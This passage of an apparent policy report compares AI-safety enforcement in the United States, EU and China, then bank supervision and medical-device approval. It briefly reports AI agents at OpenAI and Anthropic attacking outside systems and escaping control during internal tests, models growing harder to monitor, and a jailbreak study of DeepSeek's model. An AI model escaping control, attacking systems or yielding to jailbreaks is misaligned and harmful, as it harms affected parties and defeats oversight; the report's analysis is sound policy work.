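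Supporters of preemption argue that a model sold nationwide should have one set of rules, and that a small developer can't afford a lawyer for every state. Safety staff may also spend time on three slightly different reports instead of on testing. Opponents reply that Congress has no comparable law to replace the state ones, so preemption now would only remove duties. Having several sets of rules is less of a burden for frontier developers than it sounds, because the heaviest duties fall only on very large companies and New York has largely copied California.

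Whether federal preemption centralises enforcement depends on what replaces the state rules. A federal licensing law would give one body the main power over developers, while a ban on state rules with no federal replacement would leave the FTC, private plaintiffs and the Commerce Department with fewer rules to enforce. If safety practice declined after such a ban, that would be evidence about the effect of weak rules, but little evidence about the effect of the number of enforcers.

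### What the fines can deter

In the earlier deterrence example, a developer gains $40 million by skipping a required test and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The next table uses the same invented figures to show how many violations a company would have to commit for the real maximum fines to match the gain.

| Law | If detection is certain | If the chance is one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, $1 million each | 40 | 400 |
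| RAISE Act, $1 million and then $3 million each | 14 | 134 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, $2,500 for each of two defendants | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Under all of these laws, the penalty for skipping one test is far too small to deter a developer. A developer that broke both SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the same omission would pay at most $2 million for a first offence. The main weakness of the frontier AI laws is therefore the size of their penalties, not the number of enforcers.

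The maximum penalty in California's suit depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the maximum would be about $400,000 for the two defendants together. If it counted misleading statements to individual customers, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and a related statute. The total was that large because the company had sent out deceptive marketing for medical implants so many times. In the deterrence example, a penalty of that size would be too small to deter violations with a single agency, but large enough with two agencies that detect violations independently.

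The law written for frontier AI has the higher fine per violation, but the older consumer law may be the bigger threat to a developer. The consumer law is also much less predictable, and a company deciding whether to delay a launch may give little weight to a verdict that could be years away.

Enforcement can cost a company more than the fine. If a model earned $10 million a day, a four-day suspension would cancel the $40 million gain, and a court order to monitor every training run could cost more than any fine in the table. The effect of such penalties on release decisions depends on how likely companies think the penalties are, which nobody has measured.

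### Gaps and backup

The evidence from 2026 is mostly against the usual objection to having many enforcers, which is that each can leave a problem to the others. California opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI that month, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is also monitoring the rest of the industry. The FTC was by then conducting its own inquiry into developers, and neither agency waited for the other to act.

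This kind of backup is useful even if both agencies learn of an incident from the same source. If a violation is already public and two agencies each have an independent 50 percent chance of bringing a case, the chance that at least one does is 75 percent. A second agency adds much less to the chance of discovering the violation. Hugging Face discovered the July attack, and much of what the authorities knew afterwards came from OpenAI.

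OpenAI's security staff may have to explain the same incident to California, the FTC, the outside evaluators and several courts while they are trying to prevent the next one. Agencies could reduce this duplication by sharing documents. Merging them just to save a company paperwork would be a mistake, particularly if the agency that remained was the passive one.

Lobbying is a stronger objection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill in 2024 after an unusual intervention by eight of the state's members of Congress, and later signed the narrower SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York later brought its own act into line with California's, so companies that win a concession in one influential state can benefit in others. Scott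 Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, now says that choosing the narrower one was a mistake.

The same influence can raise standards, as with the California effect in car emissions. After the July attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Congress passed nothing comparable in those months, so California could move first only because states can regulate separately from the federal government.

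On balance, the American evidence does not support the claim that dispersed enforcement by itself allowed safety practice to decline. The attack showed that the reporting rule is narrow, and the fines are small no matter how many enforcers collect them. Several enforcers did respond, but after the damage was done. An agency with the power to inspect models during training might have prevented that damage, but this would be a new power, which Congress could give to one agency or several.

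### Is the regime still permissive?

It is by the definition used here, because developers still need no approval and their few binding duties mostly concern disclosure. The June order shows that the federal government can interfere with a release, but occasional intervention is different from a rule that every developer must satisfy before release.

The legal risk has nevertheless grown during 2026. A developer that hides incidents or exaggerates its safeguards could now face state suits, a federal inquiry and perhaps an order to change its methods. This may improve honesty sooner than safety, because the easiest way to avoid a deception case is to say less. SB 53 limits how little developers can say by requiring them to publish certain documents, but they still have considerable freedom over what they promise in those documents.

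If Bonta wins, OpenAI could become the first American frontier developer with binding duties on how it monitors models in training. Its rivals would not be bound by the order. They might copy the safeguards to avoid being sued next, or use OpenAI's delay to get ahead. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is self-serving, but unequal treatment is a real problem with regulating an industry one lawsuit at a time.

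## The European Union and China compared with the United States

The European Union has set safety duties in advance for every developer that offers a very large model in its market, and one body enforces them. This avoids the unequal treatment that comes with regulating by lawsuit. In China, a company needs the state's consent before it opens a chatbot to the public. If safety practice declines because enforcement is dispersed, companies under these two systems should have better safety practice than American ones.

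### One enforcer for models, many for their uses

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates both general-purpose models and AI systems. General-purpose models, such as GPT-5 or Mistral Large 3, can do many different tasks. AI systems are the products people use, and the rules for them become stricter as the use becomes more dangerous. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or work inside medical devices.

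*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for members of the European Parliament, describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Each of the 27 member states had to name its authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission listed contact points for eight of them.

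Under the EU's AI Act, who enforces the rules on a product depends largely on who built it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office exclusive power over a system if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions for specially supervised sectors. The AI Office therefore polices ChatGPT, while a national authority would police a tool for sorting applications that a recruitment firm built on OpenAI's model.

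European enforcement is thus centralised for frontier developers and decentralised for most of the companies that build on their models. But frontier developers are also subject to other laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. A year later, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

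### What the largest models must do

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must:

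- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The AI Act covers risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The companies' own safety frameworks cover mostly the same risks. American state laws mainly require developers to publish their plans for these risks, whereas the AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks, although it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

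A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model. It also agrees to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days.

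Signing the code is voluntary. Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. According to the amending law, a company that follows the code is not presumed to have complied with the Act.

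OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, although the attack fell below California's reporting threshold. The EU's incident rule worked better because the code's definition includes serious breaches that hurt nobody.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage yields the larger fine once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. In the earlier deterrence example, a single agency needed a fine of $400 million, which the European maximum exceeds once turnover passes about $13.3 billion.

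The EU differs from the United States in the duties and penalties it imposes as well as in the number of enforcers. If European enforcement works better, it will be hard to tell how much is due to having one enforcer and how much to having fines large enough to deter developers.

### Four months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the law.

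The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than thirty companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Refusing to answer is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

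The Commission's language then became sharper. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the attacks by their agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

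On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson, who replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

By then California had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC had sent subpoenas. The single European enforcer was no faster than the scattered American ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and letters to thirty companies can reveal things that a suit against one cannot. Still, the timing is a reason not to assume that a central body will act sooner.

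The AI Office's powers may also have a gap. The AI Act exempts research, and the attacks happened during tests inside the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubted that the Act extended that far, according to Stanciuc. As in California, lawmakers were thinking mainly about models on the market.

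The AI Office may also have too few staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, described by Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has some independent sources, including a panel of 60 outside experts and a channel for whistleblowers. But if most of its information comes from developers, it will miss much of what they miss or leave out.

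### The deadlines that moved

The July amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
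| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

In the amendment's preamble, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. It says companies would face much higher costs without those standards and authorities. It also says the changes don't reduce the level of protection. That is hard to accept for the 16 months when someone turned down by a faulty hiring system will lack the protection the original Act promised.

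The EU gave enforcement of one set of rules to a central body, which received its powers on time, and enforcement of another to 27 countries, many of which weren't ready. This contrast is probably the best European evidence that dispersed enforcement weakens regulation. But the European standards organisations are also central bodies, and they were late too. The high-risk rules also apply to thousands of products in dozens of industries, so they would have been harder to launch on time even with a single enforcer.

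The amendment also reduced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI to a duty to support their learning, and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. But it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and expanded the AI Office's exclusive powers. The duties on the largest models did not change.

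### What a chatbot must pass in China

The Chinese system begins before launch. Seven central agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect the following month. The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online censorship. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and complete a filing, and in practice this includes every general chatbot open to the public. For a new model, the process runs roughly as follows:

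1. The company tests its model, or hires someone to do so, and writes up the results.
2. It submits them to the cyberspace office in its province, together with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the papers and tries out the chatbot.
4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the case and adds the service to a public list if it passes.

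The process called "filing" works much like a licence. A company that builds an app on a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration with its provincial office. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the full filing. The arrangement is centralised in the sense used here because the provincial offices that do much of the work belong to one hierarchy under the CAC.

The tests mostly cover content. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks. Eight cover breaches of "core socialist values" and other forbidden content, such as attacks on state power, terrorism and pornography. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial misconduct, seven cover violations of other people's rights, and two cover unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

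The company prepares at least 2,000 questions that cover these risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company then asks at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also asks at least 300 questions that the chatbot should answer, on matters such as Chinese history and politics, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. This last test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject.

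None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a pathogen or about a model escaping its developer's control. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they also don't clearly cover a developer that uses a powerful model internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

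Most of China's measures on severe AI risks are voluntary. The government's main cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025, which covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding but general. It commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision for AI but does not specify which dangers developers must test for.

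The CAC has used its powers, taking action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. If Beijing decided to make every model pass a test on biological weapons, it could add the test to an existing process, whereas the United States would first have to create such a process.

### Why Mistral and DeepSeek still failed

One company from each region received an F in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index: Mistral in Europe, DeepSeek in China and xAI in the United States. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". If central enforcement alone protected safety practice, Mistral and DeepSeek should have scored well. Defenders of central enforcement can answer in several ways.

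The European rules may have been too new to affect Mistral's grade. The evidence for the index ends 60 days before the Commission could fine anyone, so the grade cannot measure the effect of European enforcement. It still reflects slightly badly on Europe, because the duties had been in force for ten months. The same explanation does not work for China, where the filing system had been running for nearly three years.

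A better defence of the Chinese system is that it targets other harms. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards. The American models in the study complied with 8 percent. The center belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and it tested a downloaded copy of the model without the filters used on DeepSeek's own chatbot. But one would expect this result from a regulator that checks a chatbot's political answers closely and leaves weapons largely to the developer. It suggests that the choice of which harms to test for matters more than whether enforcement is centralised.

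Mistral can't use this defence as easily, since the AI Act's duties on the largest models name many of the dangers that the index covers. Those duties apply to Mistral only if its models count as posing systemic risk, and a company with less computing power is less likely to cross the threshold. However, Mistral also got an F for current harms, so its poor result isn't due only to how it handles remote catastrophes.

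The index also rewards published safety frameworks, which neither company has. Under the Code of Practice, a company sends its framework to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore satisfy its regulator and still lose marks with the panel. This probably explains part of its grade, but not all of it, because the institute also tells Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves rather than what its developer publishes.

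The two companies may instead have scored poorly because they are smaller and further from the frontier, with less money for safety staff. Size may help, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. xAI has some of the world's largest data centres and still failed. Z.ai is also small by American standards and works under the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, yet it scored nearly twice as high.

The scores vary more within countries than between them. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one point, while Anthropic and xAI, which both operate under American law, are two points apart. The index covers nine companies, only one of them European, which is too few for more detailed statistical analysis. Still, the pattern suggests that a company's own choices affect its grade at least as much as its home government does.

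### American companies under European law

A deeper problem with comparing companies by headquarters is that the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Anthropic came first in the index and Mistral last, but the Act can't explain the difference because both companies answer to the AI Office.

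However, it could have improved safety practice at all of the companies. Their documents contain only slight evidence of this, and it is mixed. Legal duties led OpenAI to assess more kinds of risk, but they also led Microsoft to review its framework less often.

The Act's cut-off dates offer a better test than the index. A developer that released one model in July 2025 and another in September 2025 had two more years to make the older one comply. If it tested the newer model much more thoroughly, the Act might be the reason, though newer models also tend to be more capable and would get more testing anyway. A cluster of models just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would suggest that developers were limiting their training to avoid the duties that apply above it.

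For now, DeepSeek is the stronger counterexample. It is one of China's best-known developers, and it received a failing grade even though China has a powerful central regulator that reviews chatbots before launch. Central enforcement alone is evidently not enough. The EU has only just begun to test whether such enforcement helps when the rules cover severe risks and the fines are large.

### Do governments race by deregulating?

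The EU's postponed deadlines could also be a symptom of a race between governments. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 policymakers in many countries have embraced the "Regulation Sacrifice", removing rules that might slow their developers because they believe the country with the most advanced AI will be the safest. As in the models of competing companies, each government that does this gives the others a reason to follow, and they all end up with fewer safeguards and no lasting lead.

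Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and attacks three assumptions about how to reach it:

- A lead will last. In fact the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- Rules slow developers down a good deal. Abiri cites research on environmental regulation that found mostly small effects on competitiveness, and argues that clear rules encourage investment by reducing uncertainty.
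- Moving fast without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The next month, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". If they are right, a country that regulates strictly will end up using AI that its rivals built and set the rules for.

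Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap can also support this reply. A two percent lead is very easy to lose, and a rule that delays American developers by three months could be enough to erase it. Abiri can answer that a lead this small, which may not last anyway, was hardly worth having. That depends on whether a brief lead brings a permanent advantage, for instance because the leader can use its AI to speed up its own research. Neither side can settle this with data on past products.

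The evidence that strict rules reduce competitiveness is also weaker than often claimed. The EU admits in its amendment that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and only one of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index is European. But Europe also has less investment and computing power than the United States, and most of the high-risk rules haven't taken effect. The duties on large models apply to OpenAI in Europe as well as to Mistral, although fixed costs hurt a smaller company more. The environmental research isn't a close comparison either, since a cleaner factory loses little if a rival finishes a few months earlier.

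Governments' actions fit Abiri's account only in part. The US Senate refused to ban state AI rules, and California has been tightening its own. The EU made concessions on high-risk uses but kept its schedule for the most powerful models. A developer can't escape the AI Act by moving abroad, because the Act applies wherever the developer is based. That removes one of the two conditions that Carruthers and Lamoreaux found necessary for a race between governments. But a developer can still threaten to keep its models out of Europe, and governments may fear a foreign rival even if no company moves.

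An international agreement would address that fear more directly than any national rule. The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU has been warning that fierce competition leads developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, but it has not yet persuaded the Trump administration.

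The table below compares the three systems as of early December 2026, with separate rows for the two halves of the European system.

| System | Strength of the rules | Number of enforcers | Approval before release | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Light: mostly disclosure, with small fines in the AI laws | Many: state attorneys general, the FTC, the Commerce Department and private plaintiffs | No, though the government suspended access to one model | State lawsuits, federal subpoenas and one suspension, but no public case under SB 53 |
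| EU, general-purpose models | Strong on paper: duty to reduce severe risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | One: the Commission's AI Office | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Information requests, with two formal investigations reportedly in preparation |
| EU, high-risk uses | Detailed, but mostly postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities in 27 countries, plus the AI Office for some systems | An assessment before sale, by an outside body in some cases | None yet under the postponed rules |
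| China, public chatbots | Strict on content, mostly voluntary on severe risks | One lead agency with provincial offices | Yes | Hundreds of completed filings, and action against more than 3,500 AI products in 2025 |

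## Bank supervision and medical devices: what enforcement structure changed

Comparing the United States, the European Union and China can't isolate the effect of having one enforcer or several, because they differ in too many other ways. American banking allows a much cleaner comparison, because for years two sets of examiners took turns inspecting the same banks under the same rules. Medical devices allow a rougher comparison between a single American agency and dozens of private certifiers in Europe.

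### Two examiners for one bank

A US bank can get its charter, the licence to operate, from the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners read the bank's loan files, question its managers and give it a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). A bad rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and block its mergers.

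Comparing the ratings of different supervisors normally reveals little, because banks choose their charters and weak banks may choose differently from strong ones. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork. The law allowed state and federal examiners to alternate at healthy state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. They took turns on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition. If federal examiners consistently gave the same bank worse ratings than state examiners did, the difference had to come from the examiners or from how the bank behaved under them.

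The table shows who made the rating changes between 1996 and 2010.

| Rating change | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Downgrades at banks under the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at banks under the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The actual ratio is 62 to 38, or about 1.6 to 1, though for the Federal Reserve it is more than two to one. Most examinations left the rating unchanged. At a bank's first federal examination, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks. At the state examination that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100, so state examiners reversed much of the federal downgrading. The gap between federal and state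 examiners was widest in the rating for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

The banks also behaved a little differently during federal turns, reporting more bad loans, holding more capital and earning less. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. Lending grew at the same rate under state and federal examiners, so the stricter federal examiners don't seem to have reduced credit, at least in the short run.

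### Whether leniency led to failures

The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks were slower to repay bailout money after the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Individual banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were 40 percent more likely to later become "problem banks".

The rotation shows that examiners caused the difference in ratings, but it can't show that lenient ratings caused failures. Nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random, and a property crash could produce both failing banks and lenient officials. A problem bank is by definition one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so the examiners under study partly determine the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues concede that a causal reading would need further assumptions. The 2013 abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*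 stated that inconsistent enforcement makes regulation less effective, while the 2014 journal abstract said only that it "may" do so.

Another test compares state-chartered banks before and after the rotation began. Both supervisors had previously examined them in every cycle. Once the supervisors started taking turns, the banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital than similar banks outside the scheme.

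Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that sharing oversight weakens the stricter regulator. But the banks had the same two supervisors before and after the change. Supervision was stricter when the two overlapped and more lenient when each relied on the other's turn. This resembles the earlier example of two agencies that stop watching because each expects the other to. The result is a warning about gaps between enforcers and may even be an argument for duplication, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Congress had merged the two supervisors.

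The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the four economists comments on an early version of the study. Two of the economists worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators they were comparing. That is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the work, although the rotation schedule left the economists little room to choose a comparison that favoured the Federal Reserve.

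### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations, which they call control, confusion and corruption.

"Control" means that state officials protect the local economy. State examiners were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. A one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap by about half, the largest effect in the study, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about a fifth.

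"Confusion" means that examiners lack the resources to recognise a bad bank. State regulators that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to those of federal examiners. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a detectable difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency. Convictions of public officials and rankings of state integrity did not predict it. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job, states where many examiners moved into finance should have been the most lenient, but they were stricter. This last test is less convincing because the paper uses the same figure to measure how good the examiners were. Capable examiners might get more job offers and also be slightly too lenient toward future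 employers, and the figure can't separate these two effects.

Fees remain a possible motive for the states' leniency. State departments charge banks for supervision, and bigger banks pay more, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. State examiners were particularly lenient with bigger banks, which fits that motive. But bigger banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, and either of these could also explain the extra leniency.

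### Regulator shopping

The rotation worked as an experiment because banks couldn't choose their examiner. Elsewhere in finance, banks could often choose their regulator, which is called regulator shopping.

Because the insurance group AIG owned a small savings bank, the whole group was supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that specialised in savings banks. AIG's losses on complex financial contracts led to a government rescue in 2008. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS in 2007, after its previous regulators had looked harder at its property appraisals and criticised some of its riskier loans. The OTS, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, had courted Countrywide. Washington Mutual, which the OTS also supervised, became the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation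 largely blamed the failure on delays caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. Congress abolished the OTS after the financial crisis.

These cases are good evidence against letting companies choose among regulators that need their fees, but they do little to support central enforcement in general, because the OTS was itself a federal agency with nationwide authority. They also don't prove that a stricter regulator would have saved AIG, since other firms failed under other supervisors. In more systematic work, Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more lenient examiners attracted more new banks, though other features of those states may also have attracted them.

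A frontier developer can't escape a state's law by moving its headquarters, but it may be able to choose the outside auditor that the White House Accord or Illinois's law calls for. For decades, medical device makers in Europe have chosen and paid the organisations that check their products.

### Notified bodies and the FDA

A medical device needs a CE mark before it can be sold in the EU. For a riskier product, such as an artificial heart valve, the manufacturer hires a notified body, a private organisation authorised by a national government to check devices. The manufacturer can choose a body in another member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. This is a form of delegation, in which a regulator lets the company it regulates, or a body that company pays, carry out official checks. A single regulator can delegate too, as the American aviation authority did with Boeing.

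In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device can be sold. Many devices go through its 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from a clinical trial, that they are safe and effective.

Manufacturers pay notified bodies, which can affect whom those bodies think they serve. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an email describing a notified body as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treating clinical data as commercially sensitive. A bank examiner would be unlikely to describe the job that way, though one email doesn't prove lax checking.

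Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, safety alerts or recalls had affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27 percent), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent). After adjusting for device type, company size and other factors, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because the American group had only 11 cases.

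The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Manufacturers choose where to apply first. They may take their most experimental devices to Europe because the FDA would demand a trial, in which case the European group would have more problems even if both systems checked equally well.
- The sample contains only devices with European approval. If a device went on sale first in the United States and failed badly there, its maker might never have applied in Europe, so the study would have missed it. A device that failed after approval in Europe would always be included.
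- The European group includes 103 devices that never received American approval. The FDA may have kept out some bad products, but other manufacturers may simply not have applied.
- The two systems had different standards. The FDA requires evidence that high-risk devices are effective, while the European rules of the time asked mainly whether a device was safe and worked as its maker intended.

The difference in standards matters most, because the study can't separate the effect of having many private checkers from the effect of an easier test. A better study would follow the bank research and compare notified bodies with one another under the same European rules, but that requires knowing which body approved each device. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that British researchers asked the makers of 192 devices with safety alerts for details, including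 the name of the approving body, and that only four companies supplied them.

There is also some doubt about whether more evidence before approval prevents recalls. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* summarises research on high-risk devices in the American system, which found no major consistent association between serious recalls and the clinical evidence behind a device. This suggests that regulators should keep monitoring products after approving them. It doesn't show that premarket review is useless, because all of the devices studied had passed a demanding one.

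### The price of waiting

Stricter American approval takes longer. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that among devices approved in both places, the median gap between the two approvals was 1 month for devices using the 510(k) process and 36.3 months for those needing a new premarket approval. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 heart and circulation devices newly approved in Europe. Only seven had also received American approval, which came 3 to 7 years later.

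A three-year wait for a heart valve harms patients only if the valve is good, in which case some may die waiting. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly use some new devices until trial results arrive, so the effective American delay is shorter than the official one. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) weighed the benefits of testing against the delay it causes, using a model of how buyers learn about devices. The paper could not distinguish American policy from the best possible policy in its model, and concluded that Europe would gain from more testing. The American delay therefore seems to have been worthwhile overall, though it may not have been for patients with no other treatment.

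Europe has since tightened its system without centralising it. The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021. The reform was partly a response to a scandal in which a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a certificate from a German notified body. The new rules kept notified bodies but made them requalify under closer supervision. The rules also require unannounced inspections of manufacturers, stronger clinical evidence and, for some implants, advice from a panel of independent experts.

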